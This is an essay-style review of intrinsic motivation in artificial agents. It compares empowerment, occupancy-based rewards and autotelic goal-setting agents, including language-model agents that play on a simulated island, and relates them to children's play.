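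Klyubin and colleagues made the same calculation for an endless square grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stand still. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. Adding a box that won't move slightly lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst, because the box gets in the way. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now produce many combinations of its own position and the box's. On an empty grid, it would need ten steps to reach about as many outcomes. A pushable box adds nothing, however, unless the agent can sense where it is.

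A pushable box is about the simplest toy there is. An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to move next to one, even though the formula contains no term for boxes.

### The case for empowerment

The formula contains no task, so a designer can apply it unchanged to very different bodies. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) tried it on a pole hinged to a cart, a standard exercise, but left out the usual reward for keeping the pole upright. An agent that seeks only empowerment still keeps the pole up, because small pushes can send an upright pole in many directions, while a fallen one is much harder to influence. They argue that empowerment leads to situations that people would call "interesting" and "challenging", and balancing a pole does look more like a game than a chore.

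Empowerment also avoids the noisy-TV problem, because an agent can't affect the static. Yiu and colleagues compare a light switch with a dimmer dial. A two-way switch gives one bit of control, and a dial with eight reliable settings would give three. If each turn of the dial set the brightness at random, the dial would give no control, and an agent maximising empowerment would prefer the switch.

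The most ambitious argument comes from the same group, which includes the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. Children are good at working out what causes what, and psychologists have described what they learn with causal models, which are diagrams of which things influence which. But the number of possible diagrams is enormous, and the theory doesn't explain what leads a child to run the experiments that would narrow them down. Reinforcement learning explains why an agent acts, but a standard agent learns about the world only as far as its rewards require.

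Yiu and colleagues think empowerment could link discovering causes with gaining control. On a widely held philosophical account, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. An agent with high empowerment over Y has found something it can do that reliably changes Y. So an agent that seeks control will also discover causes, and discovering causes will give it more control. This fits the way babies vary their actions on rattles and busy boxes and see what happens.

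Some of the best evidence that control is rewarding in itself comes from experiments with babies and mobiles. In the 1970s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to the mobile above the cot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-old babies soon kicked to move it. In related studies, babies who could set off a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads kept doing so after they had mostly stopped looking at the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when they caused the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. In a more recent experiment, babies alternated between kicking and lying still. This moves the mobile less than constant kicking would, but it makes the effect of kicking much clearer.

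Piaget would have recognised all this as the pleasure of being a cause, and a reward for control can explain why it lasts.

### More control, or a lot of it

There are two ways to turn control into a reward, and they lead to different behaviour. One pays the agent for the level of empowerment it has. The other pays for empowerment gain, an increase in the agent's control over outcomes:

gain = E(after) − E(before)

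In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe two ways an agent can raise its empowerment. It can move to a place where its actions have more reliable effects, or it can change its own sensors and limbs. They imagine a creature living in complete darkness. Its eyes register nothing that it does, so evolution guided by empowerment would get rid of them. If the creature could make flashes of light, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flashing, whether or not the flashing was useful.

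Yiu and colleagues add that an agent can also gain empowerment by building a better model of how the world works, which they consider by far the most effective of the three ways. They complain that reinforcement learning usually treats empowerment as a feature of places, so an agent gains it by going somewhere. In a study of adults playing a video game, for instance, Brändle and colleagues measured it by whether players made objects that were useful for making further objects. But a child who works out what a lever does gains control even though she hasn't moved and her surroundings haven't changed.

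Rewarding an increase in empowerment fits play better than rewarding its level. A child who has mastered every toy in the room has high empowerment without touching any of them, so a reward for the level gives her no reason to start. If she is rewarded only when her control increases, she has to do something. This reward would also direct her to things she can nearly control, and away from toys she has mastered or can't influence.

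The original definition doesn't quite allow for this third kind of gain, however. It measures what a baby's kicks would actually do to the mobile, so she has control from the moment the experimenter ties the ribbon, whether or not she has noticed. For her discovery to count as a gain, empowerment has to be calculated from her own beliefs about kicking. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics for joining causal models to empowerment is still missing. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) goes some way towards supplying it. Its agent learns a map of which variables affect which, uses the map to choose actions that give it more control, and corrects the map with data from those actions. It then uses what it has learned on assigned tasks.

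A second difficulty with gain is that it runs out, as learning progress does. A baby who discovers that kicking moves the mobile gains one bit. When she finds that soft and hard kicks have different effects, she has three outcomes instead of two and gains another 0.58 bits. The total then stays at 1.58 bits, however many weeks she keeps kicking. Gain explains why she tries new kicks, and level explains why she might still value the mobile weeks later, but neither explains why she is still kicking it.

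Gains in empowerment may last much longer in a world that offers more to build on than a box of marbles does. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) studied children, adults and artificial agents in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft, and found that the variety of what they encountered rose fast and then levelled off, while their empowerment kept rising steadily.

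### Paying an agent to move

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to empowerment as a model of play. It starts from the observation that animals move about a great deal for no obvious reward. The paper treats food as a means of continuing to move, whereas most theories treat movement as a means of getting food or information. Under its "maximum occupancy principle", an agent tries to spread its actions, and the states they lead to, as widely as it can over the long run.

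If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* with probability π(a|s), and the world then moves to state *s′* with probability p(s′|s,a), the reward for that step is

r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

Unlikely actions and unlikely consequences earn more. The weights α and β set how much each counts. On average, the rewards add up to a sum of entropies, which is the value of being in state *s*:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

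Here E is an average over possible futures, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that entropy is the only measure that meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, small changes in probability make small differences to the score, and a path's score is the sum of the scores of its parts.

In the corridor each action has one certain result, so the second entropy is always zero, and with α set to 1 the reward is just the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The empowerment agent in the centre always chooses to stay, so its choice has no entropy and it earns 0 at each step. An agent that picks left, stay or right with equal probability earns ln 3, or 1.10 nats, at each step, and no policy can do better. With γ at 0.9, its discounted total is about 11 nats. It moves up and down the corridor and, in the long run, spends a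 fifth of its time in each cell.

Wandering at random is the best policy only because nothing in the corridor can hurt the agent. Once the agent has died or become stuck, it has only one "action" left, so it gains ln 1 = 0 nats at every later step. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore avoids dead ends. The best policy gives every available action some probability, in proportion to the exponential of the discounted value of the future it leads to. With the same γ and no noise, an action leading to a future worth 10 nats is about 8,100 times as likely as one leading to a dead end. The agent can therefore act almost deterministically when in danger and more randomly when safe.

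Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the idea in several simulated worlds. In one, an agent lived in four rooms with a little food in a corner of each, and lost a unit of energy at every step. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source. An agent moving at random starved. The occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms, and when its energy ran low it went straight to the food.

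In another, the agent was a mouse with a home, one food source and a cat that chased it. The mouse often teased the cat into chasing it round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for being alive used the same trick but ran clockwise 90% of the time.

On the cart, the occupancy agent kept the pole from falling past 36 degrees, which would have ended the run, but swung it from side to side "as if it were dancing". A simulated four-legged robot with the same objective learned to walk, and sometimes to jump and spin, without being instructed to.

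The team then put empowerment agents in two of these worlds. In the four rooms, with a horizon of five steps, the agent went to the middle of a room, left for food when its energy was low, and came back, repeating this "ad nauseam". On the cart, with a horizon of three steps, it kept the pole close to upright with constant small corrections. The little variety in its behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment, and a more exact calculation made it even more predictable.

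Empowerment's inventors wanted a rule that would help an organism survive where evolution had not yet supplied a more specific drive. Standing near the middle of the room, with food in reach, is a sensible way to survive. They never offered empowerment as a theory of play, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one. Still, anyone watching the two agents without knowing the formulas would call the dancing pole the playful one.

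### Having options and using them

What separates these agents is whose choices the formula counts. Empowerment uses the best choices that anyone could make from the agent's position. Klyubin and colleagues were candid about this from the beginning. In 2005 they wrote that an agent's potential to change the world generally differs from the change it actually makes, and in *Keep Your Options Open* they compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an agent could satisfy such a measure by remaining in a small area with many states to switch between. Occupancy uses the choices the agent really makes. Two agents in the centre of the corridor show how far apart the measures can be:

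| Agent in the centre | Empowerment of its cell | Information its own next two actions carry | Occupancy reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 2.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 2.32 bits | 2.20 bits | 1.10 nats |

The middle column also measures control, but only the control an agent actually uses. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this effective empowerment and the original quantity potential empowerment, a distinction they credit to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy. Their example is a hiker on a mountain with trails down every side. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because all the trails start from it. One that maximises effective empowerment has a set of skills, each of which takes it down a different trail. Ji and colleagues note that researchers have often used one word for both,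 and that most of the large-scale systems described in terms of empowerment have maximised the effective kind.

In the mobile studies, a ribbon connects a baby's foot to a mobile. Once the ribbon is attached, she has all the potential empowerment over the mobile that she will get, and she would keep it if she lay still. But she kicks, stops and kicks again, which is about the best way to send information through the ribbon. The studies therefore support effective empowerment, but give hardly any support to potential empowerment, the quantity that Klyubin and colleagues defined.

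Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that maximising any of these quantities means being as varied as possible within some limit. For empowerment, the limit is that the results must stay under control. Kiefer shows that occupancy, which appears to have no limit, approximates empowerment when β is negative, because the agent then tries to act in many ways while keeping the consequences predictable.

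The corridor example suggests that this unification covers only control that an agent actually uses. Changing the sign of β makes an agent avoid noise, but it doesn't stop the agent from using its options. Nothing in the corridor is random, so β makes no difference there, and an occupancy agent with a negative β still wanders from end to end instead of settling in the centre as the original empowerment agent does.

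### Could a better empowerment agent play?

A defender of empowerment can object that the Barcelona comparison used weak versions of it. The agents looked only three or five steps ahead, and an agent that looks further ahead may find more reasons to move.

In the corridor, a longer horizon doesn't help. With three steps, the agent can reach every cell from cells 2, 3 and 4, so a greedy agent starting at the left end stops at cell 2. With four steps, it can reach every cell from anywhere, so all five cells score 2.32 bits and the agent moves only if its tie-breaking rule makes it. In a more varied world, a longer horizon does let the agent take account of distant opportunities. Klyubin and colleagues point out that empowerment rises sharply when something the agent can manipulate comes within range. The agent would then move to a better position, but it would stop there once no neighbouring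 position scored higher.

Long horizons also require a lot of computation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put agents on a grid of 25 cells with food in two opposite corners. The agents couldn't tell whether a corner had food without going there. The empowerment agent, with a horizon of five steps, found one corner and stayed around it, while the occupancy agent travelled between the two. The corners were eight steps apart, so a horizon of ten steps would have shown the empowerment agent both. But with five possible actions, the longer horizon raises the number of sequences to check from 3,125 to nearly ten million, which the researchers judged too many to run. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that a far-sighted empowerment agent would be livelier, though the corridor gives little reason to expect it.

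Another possible reply is that these agents already knew how their worlds worked. A child doesn't, and perhaps an agent that had to discover what it could control would explore. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this in a grid with walls, lava that killed the agent, and ice on which it slid at random. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap to reach the rest of the grid. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most cells but often slid into the lava while trying to learn to predict its random movement on the ice. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed at its starting position and so avoided the lava.

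This happened because the agent's model made the same vague prediction for every action in a cell it had not yet visited. If all actions seem to have the same effect, the estimated empowerment is zero. The agent therefore estimated that it would have no control in unfamiliar places, and having to learn made it more cautious about entering them.

When Mantiuk and colleagues added the curiosity and empowerment rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it. They then repeated the experiment with an agent that learned from images. With empowerment alone, this agent moved around the first room but did not get through the gap, and combining the rewards had a smaller advantage than before. A mixture of curiosity and empowerment is probably a better model of a playing child than either alone. But curiosity got the agent out of its corner, and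 the curiosity reward runs out as the errors shrink, leaving only the empowerment reward.

Images cause trouble for other reasons too. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Many of those based on entropy or competence (the competence group includes empowerment) beat random exploration when agents received direct readings of their own joints. They lost this advantage in a Minecraft-like game that agents had to learn from pictures. The researchers suspect that mutual information is too hard to estimate from so much data.

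Rewarding gain is the most promising of these repairs. It would get the agent out of the centre of the corridor if the agent had something left to learn elsewhere. It would also reward the agent for making things, since a new tool or toy makes new outcomes available. But once the agent has nothing left to learn or build with in the corridor, this repair gives it no reason to walk there, whereas a child will run up and down a corridor for half an hour.

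Every version of empowerment also has a problem that comes from counting options at all. Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal, as long as the goal is equally likely to lie in any direction. When states vary continuously, the guarantee fails, and an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment but gain almost nothing from it when the goal arrives. This is because many distinguishable outcomes can be nearly the same. A girl who can put a marble in a thousand distinguishable positions along one floorboard has almost ten bits of control. If she can put it in the box, under the fridge, in the next room or in her brother's hand, she has only two bits, but she can play better games with it.

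### Is varied movement play?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their agents' behaviour playful and say it looks so "to the human eye", but they didn't check it against any definition of play. Their agents do better than the robot dog on Burghardt's criterion of freedom from hunger and fear, because their energy runs down and some have a predator. In the experiment by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, an agent with more than half its energy left roamed about and switched between food sources, but below that level it took a much more direct route to food. Animals also play mostly when they are fed and safe, and here the formula produces that pattern without a separate rule for it.

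Other criteria are harder to meet. Burghardt requires that some part of the behaviour contribute nothing to survival. Teasing the cat looks more like play than anything else these agents do, but it is also how the mouse gets its food. The chase round the obstacle may therefore not qualify, although the mouse's habit of varying the direction might. Swinging the pole is a better candidate because it does not prolong the run, and an agent designed only to last longer would stop doing it.

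Yet swinging a pole about is a rather minimal form of play, and in some surroundings the same formula produces something even less playful. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that in an open space with no dangers and no need for food, the best occupancy policy is a random walk. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also found that varied actions don't necessarily amount to exploration. They compared their occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to keep itself in preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. The two survived for about as long and chose their actions with similar amounts of randomness, but the occupancy agent moved between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent only 3.8 times.

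Setting the weight β above zero brings back the noisy-TV problem, because the agent is then rewarded for randomness in the world, including randomness it can't influence. In a version of the four rooms where one room moved the agent about at random, an agent with β at 0.3 was sometimes drawn to that room, more so when it valued the future less. In another world, the agent could open a fence and let out a pet that wandered at random. It left the fence open about half the time with β at zero and nearly always with β at one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but it could equally well be the noisy-TV problem, since opening the fence makes the world less predictable and the agent is rewarded for that. Most of their experiments set β to zero, as Kiefer points out, and so rewarded only variety in the agent's own actions.

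Kiefer also objects to the way these agents avoid death. They do so because the programmers gave a dead agent one action and no entropy, whereas a real body decays after death and its matter becomes far more disordered. An agent that maximised entropy without distinguishing itself from its surroundings ought to favour dying. The formula therefore relies on the assumption that the agent has a self to preserve. The objection is sound, but it does little to weaken the formula as a model of play, since theories of play also assume a living player.

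Play also involves being affected by things. A child playing tug-of-war wants to pull, and she wants someone to pull back. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how much its surroundings can influence what it does, which equals the surroundings' empowerment over the agent. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can conflict, so a designer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. If that holds for players, an agent built only to maximise its own control could end up with very little that can influence it.

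Neither kind of agent would behave like the girl with the marbles. The empowerment agent would tip them out, sit where it could reach them all, and stop. The occupancy agent would play with them, but it would not make her blue row. If she can fill each of ten places with a red, blue or green marble, the occupancy reward is up to 1.10 nats for each choice of colour, or 11 nats for the row. If every marble must be blue, the reward for choosing colours is zero. A defender of occupancy could reply that a rule may reduce variety now but increase it later, just as the hungry mouse briefly gives up its freedom to reach the food. Some rules do this, because a child who accepts the rules of marbles can play many different games. But the girl took the green marble out even though the blue row would bring no particular variety later.

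## What changes when an agent sets its own goals?

A goal would explain what the girl did with the green marble. If she is trying to make a row of blue marbles, a green one spoils it, so she takes it out even though she learns nothing and gains no options. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys attempts to build autotelic agents, which set their own goals and learn to reach them.

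In their scheme a goal has two parts:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal that the agent can store, and R is a function that scores progress towards it. For the blue row, z might be "ten marbles, all blue", and R might be 1 if the row fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. For rolling a marble to a particular spot, z could be the spot's coordinates and R the negative of the remaining distance. The policy takes both the state and the goal as input, so the agent acts differently with the same marbles on the same floor when the goal changes.

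The agent repeats a loop:

1. It observes the situation.
2. It picks a goal from those it can represent.
3. It acts on that goal for a while.
4. It scores the attempt with the goal's own function R.
5. It adjusts its policy to do better next time.
6. It updates its stock of goals and its way of picking among them, and starts again.

Many of these agents also learn from their misses. If a marble aimed at a cup rolls under the fridge, the agent can relabel the attempt as a success at getting a marble under the fridge, and learn how to do that.

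Agents vary a good deal in how far they set their own goals. Of the 27 systems that Colas and colleagues classify, only six learn the scoring function R for themselves, and programmers wrote it for the rest. Most can pick only goals that resemble something they have already encountered. IMAGINE is an exception. Its agent has a partner who describes in words what it might do, such as "grasp any blue thing". Desvaux and colleagues explain that the agent treats these descriptions as goals and recombines their parts into new ones, such as "grasp red cat". It explores more widely than agents that can't do this.

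Colas and colleagues also define setting a goal broadly. At the start of each round, Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks how much weight to give to curiosity and how much to the game's score. Its designers never described this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues say it counts as one if the mechanism that picks the weights is considered part of the agent. On this view, an agent owns its goals only in a rather weak sense, because ownership depends on where somebody draws the boundary around the agent.

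### Choosing the next goal

In a large world, most goals that an agent picked at random would be trivial or impossible. Some agents prefer goals of medium difficulty, and others prefer goals they have rarely tried. Others use learning progress, measured by improvement in their success at goals instead of in their predictions. MAGELLAN, a recent agent built on a language model, predicts how much progress it would make on each goal and uses those predictions to choose.

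Suppose an agent has tried each of four goals twenty times, with these invented results:

| Goal | First ten tries | Last ten tries | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay a row of ten blue marbles | 10 successes | 10 successes | 0 |
| Toss a marble into a cup | 2 | 5 | +0.3 |
| Spin a marble on the spot | 8 | 6 | −0.2 |
| Throw a marble through a keyhole | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent will mostly practise with the cup. Many agents that choose goals by learning progress measure the size of the change in their performance and ignore its direction, so this one would also go back to spinning, at which it is getting worse. It would not practise the keyhole or the blue row. Having the blue row as a goal explains why a player removes the green marble, but learning progress doesn't explain why she chose that goal, since she could already make a blue row.

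Goals also have a close connection with empowerment. Colas and colleagues point out that many recent empowerment methods maximise the mutual information between the agent's goals, Z, and the states it reaches, S:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

The first term is large when the agent pursues many different goals, and the second is small when an observer could tell from the result which goal the agent was pursuing. Eight goals, picked equally often and each with a distinct result, give 3 bits. If the eight fall into four pairs with identical results, the second term is 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits after subtraction. This quantity is effective empowerment, the control an agent actually uses, with goals in place of actions.

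### Two meanings of "autotelic"

*Autotelic* comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). In its older sense, it describes an activity done for its own sake, as in Burghardt's criteria for play and Csikszentmihalyi's work on flow. In its technical sense, it describes an agent that sets its own goals.

Setting your own goals is easy to confuse with doing something for its own sake. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues use "autotelic" for "our drive to create and pursue self-generated goals" and cite Csikszentmihalyi in support. But a woman who decides to clear her gutters by Sunday has set her own goal, and she will pursue it and judge for herself whether she has reached it, even though she isn't clearing them for the sake of it. A boy who rolls down a grassy bank all afternoon is rolling for its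 own sake, and he may have no goal beyond the next roll. Colas and colleagues say that an autotelic agent must be intrinsically motivated, but in practice they apply the word to any system that selects its own goals.

### Games as programs

Most of the agents in the survey aim at a target state, such as a position on the floor, an arrangement of blocks, or an image for the camera to match. They can check for success by looking at a single moment. Even a goal as simple as "jump twice" is awkward for them, because no single moment shows how many times the agent has jumped.

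People's games are full of goals like that. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other toys. They collected 98 games. In one, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point each time she catches or just touches it as it bounces back.

The researchers translated every game by hand into a small programming language. The catching game becomes a sequence of conditions: the player holds the ball, then the ball flies and touches a wall, and then the player holds or touches it again. A computer can run this program on a recording of someone playing and return her score, so the program is a reward function.

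The player holds the ball both before each throw and after each catch. No target state describes this game, because she has reached the final state before she begins. A measure that counts only final states therefore gives the same result whether she catches the ball or never throws it. A program can also specify how something has to happen. The player's brother could satisfy the target state "ball in the bin" by dropping the ball in, but a program can require the player to throw it.

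Davidson and colleagues found that the games shared many parts. When they broke the programs down into small structures, the five most common of the 126 accounted for nearly half of all occurrences, though half of the structures appeared only once. Players also relied on common sense about objects. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

The team then built a model that invents games. It scores a game *g* with a weighted sum:

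f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 features, such as the size of the program, whether any conditions are redundant, and whether its parts are related to one another. To set the weights θ, the researchers damaged the human games by replacing random pieces of the programs, then adjusted the weights until the intact games scored higher than the damaged ones. The model then kept an archive with one slot for each broad type of game. It repeatedly took a game from the archive, altered it at random, and kept the new version if the slot for its type was empty or held a lower-scoring game.

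A hundred people rated a selection of games on seven scales without knowing where they came from. When the model's game occupied the same slot as a human one, the raters scored the two kinds about equally on every scale, including how fun and how human-like they were. They liked the model's games less when no human game had been in the slot, finding them harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. (The raters didn't agree with one another very much, so small differences may have escaped notice.)

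In one of the less successful games, the player is supposed to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for each ball in the bin, so it is sensible to leave the golf balls alone. Any agent could maximise this score, but it is hard to imagine a person inventing the game.

The score f measures how much a game resembles games people have already made. It has no term for learning or control, yet it predicted which games people would find fun to play. Higher scores also predicted that people would find a game less creative, because the most typical games scored highest. The model therefore reflects people's taste in games but doesn't explain it.

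To study goal inference, Davidson and colleagues collected 394 more goals in a simpler game in which players launch a ball at bins, boxes and portals. One player gave ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for each box it broke on the way. Goals with more parts tended to reward a larger share of the possible shots, which suggests that players often add parts to give bonuses. A goal defined only as a target state, which an agent either reaches or misses, can't include such bonuses.

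These programs still describe only physical events. They have terms for holding, throwing, touching, and being in or on something, but none for pretending that a shoebox is a car.

### A robot that chooses what to practise

The playful robot system of Zhang and colleagues gets its goals from a language model, which phrases them as a curious person might: "I wonder what happens if I lift the lever". The system then uses the two scores described earlier to favour goals that are new but not too hard.

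In one round, the robot faced a cabinet with a half-open drawer, a black cloth and a box of tissues. The language model proposed five things to try. The system ruled out picking up the cloth because the simulator didn't support it. Closing the drawer and pulling it further open each scored 0.36 because the robot was already good at such tasks. Putting the cloth in the drawer scored 0.19 because the robot had no suitable skill. Lifting the tissue box scored highest, at 0.62, so the system chose it. The robot failed to lift the box four times, and the system then drafted a small program for centring its grip.

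Practising on goals chosen this way helped more than practising on random ones. In one simulator, the simple coding agent's success rate rose from 23.2% to 24.7% with skills from 50 rounds of random tasks, and to 32.3% with skills from 50 rounds of chosen tasks. The unpractised agent reached only 26.0% when given about the same amount of extra computing for retries during the test. In a second simulator, the full system with its practised skills solved 38.0% of tasks, compared with 21.0% for the simple agent. Skills from simulated play also raised a real arm's success at picking up and placing a cube from 30.0% to 38.8%.

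In the second simulator, however, giving the simple agent the practised skills lowered its success at picking up objects from 23% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a skill that works in one setting can get in the way in another.

The language model is also instructed not to repeat any of its last ten action-object combinations, and to change one thing after a success. This resembles the varied repetition in Burghardt's criteria, but the instructions rule out lifting the same lever over and over, as Piaget's daughter might have done.

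### Thirty hours on an island

The thirteen island agents of Cloos and colleagues had no rule for choosing goals. All of them ran on the coding assistant Claude Opus 4.7, which received a list of the objects around it, with their positions, shapes and colours, but no pictures. It could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Every hour the software cleared the assistant's working memory and returned the objects to their starting positions, but kept the notes the assistant had written in its files. Whenever the assistant stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue, and its instructions were to go on "doing whatever you want to do".

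The four signatures of play covered a wide range of behaviour. One agent set itself a challenge by placing eight cubes around a monument it called the Cathedral and trying to hop all the way round from cube to cube without touching the ground. An example of repetition with variation was an agent that drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its notes each time for a shape it had not yet made. In an example of make-believe, an agent laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, stood on it as the hour hand.

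The best example of an agent pursuing a goal for its own sake, without being too attached to it, is one that juggled. The agent believed it had kept two blocks in the air for ten rounds, and built a "Juggler's Monument" to celebrate. It then tried for fifty rounds and apparently succeeded, but noticed that the whole run had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to come down. Its program had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled the record, corrected the timing and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

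An agent interested only in a high number would have kept the fifty. This one acted as though the number didn't count unless it had really juggled, and most people who play games would agree. But the agent may simply have learned this habit in training, since people who use coding assistants want them to notice when a test has passed for the wrong reason.

Cloos and colleagues then tested what the agents had learned. They gave each of the thirteen an hour on a fresh island with an assigned goal, and compared them with thirteen identical agents whose notes were blank:

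| Assigned goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
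| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The agents kept what they had learned in their notes. The island had only enough blocks for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produced more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known the simulator allowed. Without its notes on this, one agent needed 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the peak.

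Notes could also do harm. One agent wrote that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note.

The comparison shows that thirty hours on the island helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of play, because Cloos and colleagues had no group that spent the thirty hours on assigned exercises or random actions. Zhang and colleagues did include a random group, and in their study the choice of activity mattered.

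### How much of it was the agents' own idea?

The character file described the agents as curious and easily bored, which was roughly a curiosity reward written in English. So the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of things the agents did.

This is reassuring about the towers and the drawings, but less so about play, because the catalogue of play episodes covers 23 runs, all with the character file. Agents without the file may have played just as much, but the evidence on them covers what they did, not how playfully they did it. They also still received the message asking them to continue, although agents didn't have to act on it, and some in the main experiment took breaks by replying with a single dot and doing nothing.

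A language model compiled the catalogue from the agents' records and found 682 episodes. An episode needed to show only one of the four signatures, and adopting a new goal counted as a self-made challenge. This test is much looser than Burghardt's. The model was told it could report no episodes, and it had to cite something the agent did, not just something the agent wrote. Still, the total is a better measure of how often the agents set themselves goals than of how often a biologist would say they were playing.

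The choice of model made a large difference. With the same character file, the judge found about 38 episodes per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. A body, an island and an instruction to be curious aren't enough to produce much of this behaviour.

That points to training, and all these models learned from a vast amount of human writing. Their games included basketball and bowling, and their drawings included Orion and the Southern Cross, none of which anyone would invent from twelve cubes and a ring. But children borrow too. The girl who drives a shoebox under the table has seen cars, and probably other children pretending to be cars. Whether the agents also borrowed the appearance of enjoying their games is a harder question, which we can't answer from their behaviour alone.

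### Can a goal chosen for learning be pursued for its own sake?

An agent that picks its goals by learning progress seems to play in order to learn, since it stops tossing at the cup as soon as its aim stops improving. Colas and colleagues similarly write that such an agent has, in a way, the goal of learning about one region of its possible goals, and the particular tosses serve that goal.

A defender can reply that the rule for selecting a goal may be instrumental even though the pursuit isn't. During a toss, the policy responds only to the function R for the cup, which doesn't include learning progress. Colas and colleagues mention a parallel in humans, who discover skills without aiming at any particular future task, even though this behaviour emerged from evolution, which favours reproduction. We don't conclude from this that a girl rolls marbles in order to reproduce. Similarly, a father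 may buy a jigsaw because he thinks it will be good for his son, and the boy may do it because he likes jigsaws.

The reply is right about the single toss. It is less convincing about the afternoon, because evolution and the father select from outside and then leave the child alone, while the autotelic agent repeatedly does the selecting itself. A man who takes up chess to keep his memory sharp may be completely absorbed in a game. But if he tests his memory after every game and gives up chess as soon as his score stops rising, he is playing for the sake of his memory. An agent that selects goals purely by learning progress behaves like this man. An agent that picked goals at random, or kept some long after mastering them, would have a better claim to be pursuing them for their own sake.

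Even during the toss, the agent may value the wrong thing. If R gives a point for a marble in the cup, throwing is only a means, and an efficient agent would walk across the room and drop the marble in. The richer goals of Davidson and colleagues help because they are programs, and a program can give the point only for a throw from the far side of the room. Throwing is then part of the goal, and the agent can't reach the goal without throwing. This brings the technical sense of "autotelic" closer to the older one.

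### Playing without a reward for it

While the island agents built their towers and stood on their clock faces, nothing calculated their learning progress, their empowerment or any other reward, and the underlying model didn't change. So a machine can act playfully without an explicit reward for curiosity or control.

Curiosity and control may still have something to do with the agents' choices. The people whose writing the model learned from presumably had both, and training may have given the model habits that would otherwise have to come from rewarding curiosity and control. The measures might also predict what the agents did. An agent's choices could follow learning progress even if the agent never calculates it, just as a gull flies without calculating lift. Cloos and colleagues kept complete records of every run, so someone could work out how fast each agent was learning at each activity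 and check whether that predicts what it did next. They don't report such a test.

In one episode, agents threw blocks from different points in a jump and wrote down the heights, much as a learning-progress agent would. Another agent, which drew 25 figures with the same few objects, is harder to classify. It could already put a cube where it wanted, so it had little left to learn about placing cubes, but it kept looking for shapes it hadn't made. A novelty reward could explain that if it counted pictures instead of positions, though someone would first have to decide to count pictures.

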